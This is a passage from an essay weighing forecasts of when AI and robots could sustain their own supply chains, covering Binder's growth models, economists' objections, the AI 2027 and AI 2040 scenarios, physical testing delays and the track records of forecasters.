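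Another simple model shows how an automated sector could grow up inside the existing economy. Let *Y* be the yearly output of the existing economy, and suppose that investors put a share *f* of it into automated factories. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* grows by *gK* + *fY* a year. If it starts with nothing, then after *t* years

*K*(*t*) = (*fY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

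At first, nearly all the automated sector's growth comes from outside investment, because a small sector has little to reinvest. If each dollar of yearly output requires *v* dollars of capital, total output has doubled when *K* reaches *vY*, because the automated sector then produces as much as the old economy. That takes ln(1 + *gv*/*f*)/*g* years. The table uses *v* = 3.

| Share of output invested | Years to double, *g* = 0.6 | Years to double, *g* = 0.3 |
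|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |

The United States now puts about 13% of its output into physical capital. Binder gets about five years for that share and about twelve for 0.1%, close to the figures in the middle column. Cutting investment to less than a hundredth of its current level adds only eight years, because compounding soon accounts for most of the growth. Halving the growth rate matters more when the initial investment is small.

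Binder's full model of the transition divides the economy into 71 industries and keeps household consumption at or above today's level. Production of machinery and metals can double within months because so little of today's output goes into making them. Energy is the slowest essential industry to grow because it already makes up a large part of the economy and takes a lot of capital to expand. In the August essay, Binder reports that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

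Energy output first doubles after four to five years under most of the savings rates and delays that Binder considers plausible. With a low savings rate of 30% and a one-year delay, it takes almost seven years. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. This growth is roughly in line with Denain and Rivière's more optimistic estimates for a surge in demand, although their surge starts before robots can do every job.

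### Chips, trade and missing knowledge

Input-output tables record what companies buy and sell. They include a fab's engineers as wages, which Binder replaces with robots and computing, but they don't record what the engineers know. The model therefore assumes that AI has already learned to run a fab, which Lee doubts will happen soon. In a reply under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder acknowledges that the calculation assumes someone has already done the research needed to create AI and robotic workers.

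In the same discussion, one reader said they had expected advanced chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, and doubted that extra spending could speed up such a complex industry. Binder answered that chips are only a small part of the capital an economy needs, and that an economy could compensate for long delays by building more capacity. But Binder conceded that the average for a larger industry in the data might hide a chip bottleneck.

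That concession matters because a small industry can still stop all the others. The table of inputs separates 398 industries, but the capital data cover only about 70 groups, so a leading-edge fab is assigned the average capital figures for a much broader group of manufacturers. The model also assumes that any industry can double its output if it gets twice the inputs. ASML would need time to train suppliers and test new production lines for its extreme ultraviolet machines, however much steel and electricity it had. Another reader suggested that an economy might expand production of simpler chips quickly even if the most advanced ones lagged behind. Those simpler chips would be more useful for controlling robots than for large AI models.

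Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy that imports nothing. This fits a study of self-sufficiency in one way, since the world as a whole cannot import. But the tables describe American production, so they leave out TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's in the Netherlands. Binder in effect assumes that American producers could make the imported goods with much the same inputs they now use for similar goods.

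As a check, Binder applied the method to 18 rich countries, using coarser data and assuming free labor and current operating levels. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. The general result therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry. But countries with similar industries also have similar gaps in their statistics, so the agreement can't rule out a bottleneck that none of the tables show. Binder couldn't find reliable data for China, which makes most of the world's humanoid robots, but expects China's rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labor and less machinery.

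Keeping production methods fixed probably makes the estimate too low, because companies chose today's methods to save on expensive human workers, often by using more machinery. In the comments, Binder reports that older US tables also give faster growth. But Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that investors need compensation for the value GPUs lose as better technology arrives. This matters more for profits than for physical output.

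### The economists' case for slower growth

Many economists expect AI to have far smaller effects. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Binder objects that such estimates assume AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2023.

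Jones and Tonetti's own forecast is harder to dismiss, because they let automation speed up. In their model, companies automate a task when using machines becomes cheaper than paying people. Machines improve faster than workers do, so productivity at a task grows faster once it is automated. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the growth in US business productivity through 2023 would not have happened. But the tasks that people still do are weak links that slow growth across the whole economy.

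When Jones and Tonetti project the historical pattern forward, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, though not until around 2060. These dates are tentative because the paper is a preliminary draft and its measure of past automation comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over.

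Coey observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model's basic building blocks would have been familiar to an economist ten years ago. That is a fair criticism of the first projection, which assumes that AI will automate work much as earlier machines did. A system that could learn any job would break this pattern. But the weak-links argument doesn't depend on the pattern, and Binder's argument about the last task in 20 also relies on weak links.

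The two forecasts are therefore more compatible than they look. Jones and Tonetti try to predict when machines will take over the last tasks, and in their model growth explodes only once that happens. Binder assumes they already have. *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a similar point, that forecasting slow growth implicitly means forecasting that full automation won't happen.

They also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast income, while Binder counts physical output and doesn't try to convert it into gross domestic product (GDP), because machines would become very cheap as they became very plentiful. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell goes further and says real GDP "is not a quantity". An economy could double its steel, electricity and robots every year while its measured GDP grew much more slowly.

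Some economists doubt that growth would stay fast, even after full automation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts that AI will speed up progress a great deal, but criticizes forecasts that rely on the AK model, in which doubling capital always doubles output. Binder's model, which covers hundreds of industries, also has this property. Albrecht notes that returns could eventually fall if production needs something people can't make more of, such as land.

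Such limits must apply at some point, but they don't show that growth would be slow at first. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) criticizes many such arguments for not estimating how much growth the limits would still allow. Binder tries to estimate this for minerals and energy, and finds enough for several doublings.

A reader of Binder's post asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another replied that countries or companies could use it for an arms race or another huge project, regardless of what ordinary consumers wanted. The first reader thought these scenarios were too specific to be what would normally happen. The objection has some force for an economy that still serves people. Binder relies on competition to answer it, because owners who reinvested less would fall behind those who reinvested more.

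### Possible growth and likely growth

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) argues that Binder has shown that such an explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This criticism largely holds for the calculation, which gives the fastest growth that a set of production methods allows. The lower estimates account for consumption and delays, but still assume that owners direct investment toward growth with few mistakes.

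Binder argues that it would actually happen because governments are rivals. If one country banned the robots, the argument goes, others would become far richer and stronger by allowing them, and eventually one would. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last forever, but it is weaker evidence about how fast growth would be, since permits, land disputes and local opposition could slow construction everywhere even if no country banned robots.

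To be self-sufficient, an automated economy only has to build machines faster than they wear out. It could do this even if it took much longer than a year to double, and Binder's estimates leave a wide margin. Even if mining and fuel extraction needed 20 times as much capital as they do now, the growth rate would be 0.17, before accounting for delays. If the input-output tables are wrong, the economy would probably still expand, but more slowly than estimated.

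These estimates don't predict when the expansion could begin. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years' delay in adopting it matters little by comparison. Energy output might double five years after full automation becomes possible, which would be 2037 if that happened in 2032, or 2070 if it happened in 2065. Someone could therefore accept every number in the model and still share Lee's median of 50 years.

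Lee expects a wait of 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and a hundred million robots. Binder's model weakens the case for such a long wait, since with plants running day and night, hundreds of millions of robots are at work by the eighth year. But Binder assumes that robots are cheap and capable from the start, while Lee's estimate includes the time engineers would need to make them so.

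## Whether more intelligent AI would shorten the physical work

If AI did most of the engineering, making robots cheap and capable might take less than 10 to 20 years. The shortest estimates of when AI could sustain itself depend on this speedup. Cotra and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, expect AI to become very good at research first and then learn physical work quickly.

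### From AI research to factories

The argument has four steps. Cotra gave reasons for them on Planned Obsolescence and in the conversation between Cotra and Lee.

1. AI systems take over AI research. Cotra thinks the ingredients may already be in place, since coding agents can work for a long time, start helper agents and leave notes for one another. Once AIs contribute more to research than people do, there will in effect be millions of AI researchers instead of thousands.
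2. The AIs invent systems that learn new skills from far less data. Cotra expects this because such a large research workforce would speed up progress enormously.
3. The new systems learn to mine, make chips and repair power lines. Cotra thinks very broad training will teach them many of these jobs at once, as it did with office work.
4. Companies build enough robots and put AI to work in enough places. Cotra expects them to have a head start, because people are already trying to automate factories and software in parallel.

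Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, expects much less of a head start. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicted that companies would automate AI research before other work, and that most people would still be doing their jobs in much the same way when superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at everything) arrived. Robot production would then have to grow extremely fast from something close to today's industry.

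### What the results of 2026 support

The evidence is strongest for AI taking over AI research. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that automation is already speeding it up greatly. Mathematics has also moved faster than many people expected. On Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker "would not be that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859, within five years. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

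AI can evidently do original work at the highest level, but mathematics is unusually convenient because a computer can check a formal proof and a failed attempt uses only computing time. AI researchers, by contrast, often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, which can occupy many chips for weeks.

Skeptics therefore argue that AI research can't race ahead of the physical work, because a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for factories to make more chips. Scott Alexander, who helped write one of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that, on this view, each small gain in intelligence would let AI run slightly more of industry. The extra chips from its factories would then allow the next small gain, and the whole process would take decades.

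The AI Futures Project replies that better researchers get more out of the same chips. About half of AI's past progress came from better methods and half from more computing power. If AI researchers improve methods *m* times as fast while computing power grows at its usual pace, overall progress speeds up by a factor of about (*m* + 1)/2. Improving methods four times as fast gives 2.5, and ten times as fast gives 5.5, slightly above the project's own figures of about 2 and 5. This reply to the skeptics works only if AIs can find better methods without running many more experiments. The project thinks they can, partly because good researchers choose their experiments better.

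Mathematics is weaker evidence that AI will learn from less data. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarizes a later interview, Kokotajlo considers AI's need for large amounts of data the strongest candidate for a remaining barrier. He says this matters less for AI research because AIs can generate huge amounts of data for it. That makes AI research easier to automate, but AI could automate it and still need a lot of data to learn other tasks. AIs can't generate practice at relining an etching chamber in the same way, because each attempt occupies a real machine.

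The argument requires AI that learns efficiently, and a footnote to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives a figure for how efficiently. One of the scenario's AIs can learn any person's skills with about 4,000 times as much computation as that person used. *AI 2027* estimates that the human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a 30-year-old has used about 10<sup>24</sup> and the AI would need 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The fictional company's chips perform 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, so this would take them about 28 hours. At that speed, computing power would hardly limit how fast the AI learned a trade. But the AI would still need experience of the trade, and nobody has recorded any for many jobs in the stack.

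Apple's robot tests are more relevant to physical work than the proofs, because a general AI model learned many two-armed tasks in simulation from a few dozen attempts at each. A person might need about as many. But a simulated robot can start again immediately after a failure, while a robot that cracks a part in a real fab has to wait for a replacement.

Kokotajlo and Lee both compare robots with airplanes. Lee points out that nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch, and suspects that the human body may have similar advantages over steel and plastic. Kokotajlo accepts that people may keep a few such advantages for a while but doesn't think they matter much, and imagines superintelligences in a data center steering robots like Tesla's Optimus through each weld and screw. Each could be right about some jobs. Engineers can design a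 new factory around what robots do well, as they built runways for airplanes, but a robot that repairs an existing chip fab has to work in spaces designed for people.

### The building boom in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company from 2025 onward. In this scenario, AI reaches the level of human experts in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Physical production then expands within about two years.

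| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | The United States and China create special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and governments waive most rules |
| End of 2028 | The zones make a million new robots a month |
| Late 2029 | The zones are overcrowded, so governments create more around the world |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy fills the old zones and large parts of the ocean |

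People do much of the early building, and the AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity, which by itself would double in about a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2030 as the earliest date by which AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without people, a little over two years after superintelligence arrives in the scenario.

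Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that much of the scenario was guesswork. It described roughly the course of events they thought most likely, but their median dates for AGI were later than the scenario's, ranging from 2028 to 2035.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the estimate of construction speed started from the conversion of industry in the Second World War, plus a guess that superintelligent managers could go about five times as fast. The guess is based on the best industrialists building much faster than average ones, which suggests that human managers are far from any limit. Kokotajlo reasons that if Elon Musk can build twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

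This is reasonable evidence that better management would help, but it doesn't show that every part of the work could speed up equally. Tesla's Shanghai factory took eight months to build, and cutting that to four seems possible for a car plant. Halving the time for a chip fab would be much harder, because a fab also needs specialized machines from companies that are short of capacity.

A million robots a month is also well beyond current trends. Makers shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026. If all the robots in the scenario were humanoids, output would have to double about every four months, instead of the current seven, to reach 12 million a year by the end of 2028. Even with a surge in demand, Denain and Rivière call 5 to 10 million a year plausible at the end of 2030, two years after the date in *AI 2027*. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since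 the scenario's robots come in many kinds and have superintelligent designers. However, Denain and Rivière point out that output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open, and a better design doesn't remove that delay.

In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would delay the robots. "Enormously," Kokotajlo replied. "That's why it takes a whole year." Kokotajlo argued that the wartime examples already included such delays, and that nobody had named a specific shortage serious enough to change the scenario, despite having looked into several minerals that people proposed. Precision reducers are a better candidate for such a shortage than minerals, but factories can make more of them within a few years, so a shortage would delay the scenario without ruling it out.

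### *AI 2040*: a plan with limits on growth

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is in its own words "a recommendation, not a prediction". It forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if governments don't act, and describes how the United States and China could delay it until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two countries put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect. They let AI improve under a shared limit in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people. They confine AI-driven growth to monitored economic zones. Around 2040, once they are confident that the AIs will behave as intended, they hand over some powers of government and allow superintelligence.

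Growth is very fast even with these limits. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a growth rate of about 85% a year by 2032–33, after which countries agree that their economies will no more than double in any year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. A reader of the announcement quoted a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or doubles every 16 months. According to the footnote, output would grow more if governments hadn't agreed to limit AI progress and robot production.

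These dates depend on a treaty, and the authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening, so the dates aren't estimates of when AI could sustain itself. Some of the jobs that remain at an 8% employment rate could also be essential, so that rate doesn't show that AI could manage without people. But in the plan, robots are already building apartment blocks and making most goods in the mid-2030s, when AIs are no more capable than the best people. The authors evidently don't think that automating most physical work requires superintelligence.

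*A Short Summary of AI 2040* praises the plan but wishes the authors had explained their robotics forecasts in more detail. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists excessive economic optimism among the ten most common criticisms. He agrees that the projections are too optimistic, though "not crazy", and thinks the plan would still make sense with much slower growth. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that it was hard to know where to start, and sees a deep divide between people who think superintelligence "implies near-omnipotence" and people who don't.

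In an online discussion of the project's forecasts in 2026, one commenter defended them by arguing that anyone who expects AI to automate AI research soon should also expect robots that can build power plants and fabs. Another, who had spent a lot of time at industrial sites, disagreed and said that even folding sheet metal is brutally difficult for machine learning. This second commenter thought that factories able to build more factories would take years to get running, even on an extremely aggressive schedule, because of permits, raw materials and logistics.

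### Waiting for results

Suppose a project needs *n* trials, one after another. Each trial takes time *t*, and the engineers then need time *h* to study the result and plan the next one. The project takes *n*(*t* + *h*). An AI that thinks faster reduces *h*, and one with better judgment may reduce *n*. Neither changes *t*, which depends on the equipment and the process.

The table shows two invented examples. A new chip process takes six months per trial and two months of thinking, while a new robot part takes a week per trial and a week of thinking.

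| | People, 10 trials | AI thinks 100 times as fast | AI also needs only 3 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip process | 6.7 years | 5 years | 1.5 years |
| Robot part | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | 3 weeks |

Thinking 100 times as fast saves only a quarter of the time on the chip process. Most of the saving comes from needing fewer trials, so the disagreement is largely about how many trials a very intelligent AI could avoid. Zvi thinks it could avoid many, and that people often say a question needs a physical experiment when they lack the skill to answer it another way.

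Arvind Narayanan, who thinks developers have to test their systems in real conditions, is much more doubtful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist at Princeton, compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and change how people worked. The comparison is less persuasive for a new factory designed by AI, though its machines would still need to be tested in use.

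Some tests go faster with more machines. If 1,000 robots each work for 60 hours (two and a half days) without a breakdown, engineers can be about 95% confident that the average time between random failures is at least 20,000 hours. But this works only for failures that are as likely on the first day as later. A part that wears out after three years will pass the test however many robots the engineers run.

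The silver in the Titan supercomputer's resistors took years to corrode noticeably, even with thousands of GPUs running at once. Engineers can age parts faster by heating them or exposing them to corrosive gas, but they have to know which kind of damage to test for. This example partly supports Zvi's view, since chemists had long known that sulfur attacks silver. A designer with complete knowledge of chemistry might have chosen a different resistor.

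Kokotajlo mentions SpaceX as an example of how fast a well-run company can move. But SpaceX's first three launches failed, and it reached orbit only in 2008, six years after its founding. A superintelligence might have prevented some of those failures. Preventing all of them would have required predicting how a new machine would behave in every condition that mattered.

Other delays come from slow physical processes rather than a lack of knowledge. Concrete keeps gaining strength for weeks after workers pour it, and a cargo ship takes weeks to cross the Pacific. A good planner can schedule other work during these waits, so the total delay is shorter than their sum, but some will still hold up the whole project.

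In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect very fast industrial growth, but they expect it to start after the rapid growth in AI capabilities and to happen more slowly. This is partly because robot technology improves more slowly than AI software. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years. Robots also take longer to make more robots than AI takes to improve AI.

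### Machines that grow

AI might avoid many of these delays by using something other than robots and chip fabs. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in biology laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a related idea, atomically precise manufacturing, or building objects by putting atoms or molecules exactly where the designer wants them. They describe it as the third phase of industrial growth, after AI-directed workers and self-copying factories. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

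Biology shows that such machines can exist. A bacterium takes in simple chemicals and makes all its own parts, so it has complete closure, which no factory does. Much like von Neumann's self-copying machine, it both follows the instructions in its DNA and copies them. Kokotajlo notes that grass can double in a few weeks and algae in a few hours, and concludes that a robot economy could in principle double as quickly.

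*AI 2027* takes this further and describes hypothetical algae that double twice a day and cover the oceans within two months. The arithmetic is right, since a cell covering one square micrometer would need 88 doublings, or 44 days, to cover the world's 360 million square kilometers of ocean. Real algae don't do this because they can sustain their doubling times only in good conditions, and before long they run out of nutrients and animals eat them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the limit by assuming that raw materials are available.

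An organism that copies itself also doesn't run an AI. Living tissue can compute, as brains do, but a human brain takes many years to grow and train, and nobody knows how to run a large AI model on one. In *AI 2027*, other organisms turn the algae into useful products that supply floating factories. If the AIs still ran on chips, some of those factories would have to make the chips, so organisms might replace mines and chemical plants before they replaced chip factories.

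Biology provides little evidence about how long the design would take. Evolution took billions of years, but an AI could plan ahead, which evolution can't. People have mostly modified existing organisms. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes by removing genes from a larger set, and didn't know what 149 of the remaining genes did. An AI would have to understand cells much better than that to design a new kind of organism that made industrial materials.

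Experiments with microbes are quicker than experiments in chipmaking. A culture can grow overnight, so an AI might run a trial every week and finish a hundred in a row in about two years. If each trial of a chip process took six months, a hundred would take 50 years. Laboratories also cost much less than fabs and could run many experiments at once. An AI that was very good at biology would therefore spend less of its time waiting than one that was very good at chipmaking.

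Cotra finds it hard to argue that the probability of this route is very low. Cotra describes the disagreement with Lee as being about how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best people could discover radically new technology. Lee doesn't rule it out and thinks enough smart AIs would probably "figure something out", but finds it plausible that they would need a different kind of technology that took decades to develop. Neither can point to a comparable case. An AI might need a hundred trials or ten thousand. At one a week, ten thousand trials would take nearly two centuries, unless the AI could run many of them at the same time.

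Even a modest chance that tiny machines succeed could change a forecast. Suppose that robots have a 40% chance of making AI self-sufficient within ten years, and that tiny machines have a 20% chance of doing so if robots don't. Including the second route raises the total from 40% to 52%, which makes self-sufficiency slightly more likely than not. But both routes need AI that is much better at research than today's, so a forecaster who became less confident of getting such AI within ten years would have to lower the chances of both.

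## How the forecasts have been made and revised

Most AI forecasts give dates for some kind of cognitive work, such as programming or research. Cotra and Lee are among the few who have estimated when AI could become self-sufficient, so readers who want other estimates have to infer them from forecasts of other milestones. Forecasters base their dates on personal judgment, past technologies, surveys, trends and explicit models, and several have moved their dates by a decade or more.

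### Personal judgment

Cotra and Lee both used personal judgment rather than a formula to estimate when AI systems could become self-sufficient. Personal judgment can account for things nobody has measured, such as how much a fab depends on what one technician remembers. But other people can't check the steps, and they often have to wait years to find out whether the estimate was accurate.

In January 2026 Cotra also made a forecast with a much earlier deadline. She gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance of existing by the end of that year, and AI that could outperform the world's leading expert in every field a 5% chance. If self-sufficiency came that soon, she expected it mainly from AI of about this level, which would quickly learn to run its supply chain with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots then being made each year, or with other machines already in place. If nearly all of the 2.5%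 depends on this route, Cotra was giving such an AI roughly an even chance of becoming self-sufficient by the end of the year. Lee expects that getting from a good prototype robot to enough robots will take at least ten years.

The two forecasts imply very different chances for any single year. Cotra's rises from 2.5% at the end of 2026 to 50% in early 2036, which implies a chance of about 7% in each year between. Lee's figure of under 10% in 20 years implies at most about 0.5% a year, and his median of 50 years implies about 2% a year after the first 20.

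Cotra's record on shorter-term forecasts is mixed, and none of them tests her judgment about mines or fabs. For 2025 she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark and underestimated revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $17 billion a year by December, but the figure was about $30.5 billion. For 2026 she was too cautious about software. She also listed five tasks that AI probably wouldn't manage that year, including writing from scratch a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal would publish. That prediction looks wrong after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, though she had expected to be wrong about one of the five.

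### Sidewalk robots and driverless taxis

Lee's main evidence is the history of two technologies he has covered as a reporter. In 2020 he went to George Mason University in Virginia to see delivery robots from the company Starship, which are wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. He recalled in his conversation with Cotra that he then wrote an article suggesting the robots would soon be everywhere.

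Starship was optimistic too. In August 2019 it planned to be on 100 university campuses within two years, but six years later it was on about 60. Its total deliveries still grew from 100,000 to 9 million by October 2025, when it had about 2,700 robots and planned to have 12,000 by 2027. In June 2026 Lee described it as far bigger than before but not everywhere.

He can't tell exactly why it didn't grow faster. He doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough, and guesses that engineers had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people had to look after them, and that delivering lunch wasn't very profitable.

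In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, about three years late. Waymo's growth plans missed by much more. In 2018 it announced that it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day. In February 2026 it was giving a little over 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day, with a few thousand cars.

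But growth was fast once the software worked well. Waymo had given about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024, so rides were doubling roughly every seven months, about as fast as humanoid robot production is now. Even at that rate, Waymo would need a little over five years to match Uber, which handles more than 30 million trips a day, including deliveries. Waymo could therefore grow very rapidly and still need years before most taxis are driverless, as Lee expects.

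Cotra thinks these cases are a poor guide to general-purpose AI. A self-driving system handles a wide range of situations but can only drive, so automating another job requires a new project. If general-purpose robots learn many jobs at once, as she expects, engineers might go through something like Waymo's long struggle once instead of once per industry. Cotra also thinks software was the main obstacle for self-driving cars, and Waymo's growth since 2024 supports this.

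Starship fits her argument less well, because its robots worked in 2020 but still spread slowly. Collier suggested that the profit from automating a TSMC fab would be much clearer than that from delivering lunch. That seems right for fabs, but Starship may be a good guide to how quickly automation will spread to the small, scattered jobs elsewhere in AI's supply chain.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, so the essay suggests ten years as a simple estimate, or less if AI can organize its own adoption. The 10- and 20-year figures match the range Lee allows for robots, although the spread of robots also depends on designing hardware such as arms.

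In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. They argued that the Industrial Revolution involved more than added horsepower, since farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at about the same time. They expect very smart AI to be one of many changes that the economy needs.

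Comparisons like these show how long people have taken to adopt machines that already worked, but not when AI will be able to run a mine. There is also no agreed way to decide whether the personal computer, the taxi or the steam engine is the best comparison.

### What AI researchers expect

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

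The gap of 69 years is hard to justify, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Researchers who were asked about occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think harder about obstacles. Respondents may also have pictured a list of test problems when they read "every task", but plumbers and judges when they read "every occupation". Cotra similarly complains that people can interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" in very different ways.

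Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers asked for the chance that a milestone will be reached by a given year tend to imply later dates than those asked for the year by which it will have a given chance of being reached. The survey asked the question both ways and combined the results.

Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, conducted a year before. The first had moved from 2060 to 2047, or 13 years, and the second from 2164 to 2116, or 48 years. The researchers had seen ChatGPT in the meantime, but probably few of them had learned anything new about surgery or truck driving.

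The survey covers physical work, which most AI forecasts leave out, but neither of its questions is about self-sufficiency. Researchers were supposed to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it, and self-sufficiency depends on both. However, a self-sufficient AI wouldn't need to match people at every occupation. It could do without hairdressers, and its mining machines could be slower and more expensive than human miners.

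Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a more recent set of forecasts, in which people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. But the article notes that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level intelligence late, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of what matters. It names this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Mechanize. For the same reason, someone could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong by decades about when AI could sustain itself.

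### Extending a trend

Trends are easier to check than intuitions, but small changes in a growth rate make a large difference to a forecast after a few years. The table starts from the 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025 and projects production to 2031 at different growth rates.

| Output doubles every | Humanoids made in 2031 |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 66 million |
| 7 months | 20 million |
| 9 months | 4.1 million |
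| 12 months | 1.0 million |

The top row is a little below Denain and Rivière's projection of 75 million, presumably because their six-month figure is rounded. Using this year's pace of about seven months instead of the trend they measured cuts the projected number of robots by more than two thirds.

When Cotra asked about extrapolating, Lee said that robot production and cost become very predictable once everyone agrees that robot bodies are as good as human ones and production is doubling every year. Manufacturers often find that each doubling of total production cuts unit cost by a fixed percentage. At 20%, a robot that first cost $100,000 would cost about $10,700 after ten doublings. Lee's doubts were about repairs, for which there is no comparable public trend.

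Cotra expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow 3.6-fold in 2026, to $110 billion a year. If it kept growing that fast, it would pass $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy, in the first half of 2032. That date is early, but it is not a forecast of self-sufficiency, because AI systems might still depend on people for an essential 5% of the work.

Many forecasts of AI software depend on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In January 2026 the longest horizon at 50% reliability was about five hours, and Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by December. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra soon called her forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that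 the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

She also began to doubt that the trend would stay meaningful. One person has to hold a one-hour debugging task in their head, but a team can split up a month's work. If AIs can reliably do two-week tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, they might suddenly be able to handle projects of any size. They couldn't divide up physical practice in the same way if a fab had only one machine to spare.

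### Models based on computing power

The oldest explicit models estimate how much computing power is needed to match the human brain, and then when people will be able to afford that much. If the requirement is *N* times what is affordable now, and affordable computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait is (ln *N*)/(ln *g*) years. When *N* is a million, the wait is 12.6 years if affordable computing power triples each year and 6 years if it grows tenfold.

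In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this approach to predict human-level machines by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. He had raised his estimate of the brain's speed from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, but computing power was doubling every 18 to 24 months, so this explains only about five to seven years of the 30-year delay. Much of the rest seems to come from a change in what he was predicting. His first date was for a supercomputer that could match the brain, and his second was for the last of four generations of general-purpose robots, each taking about a decade. His 2040 forecast is therefore one of the few early ones that include time to build bodies. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) also reasoned from computing power, and in about 2000 they predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s.

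Cotra's 2020 report was a much more detailed model of this kind. It estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a brain, allowed for better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending, and arrived at a median of 2050 for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that the report predicted the current AI boom and that its assumptions mostly held up better than its critics' did, but that the 2050 date is no longer plausible. Underestimating one growth rate can make such a forecast decades too late, even if the model's structure is right.

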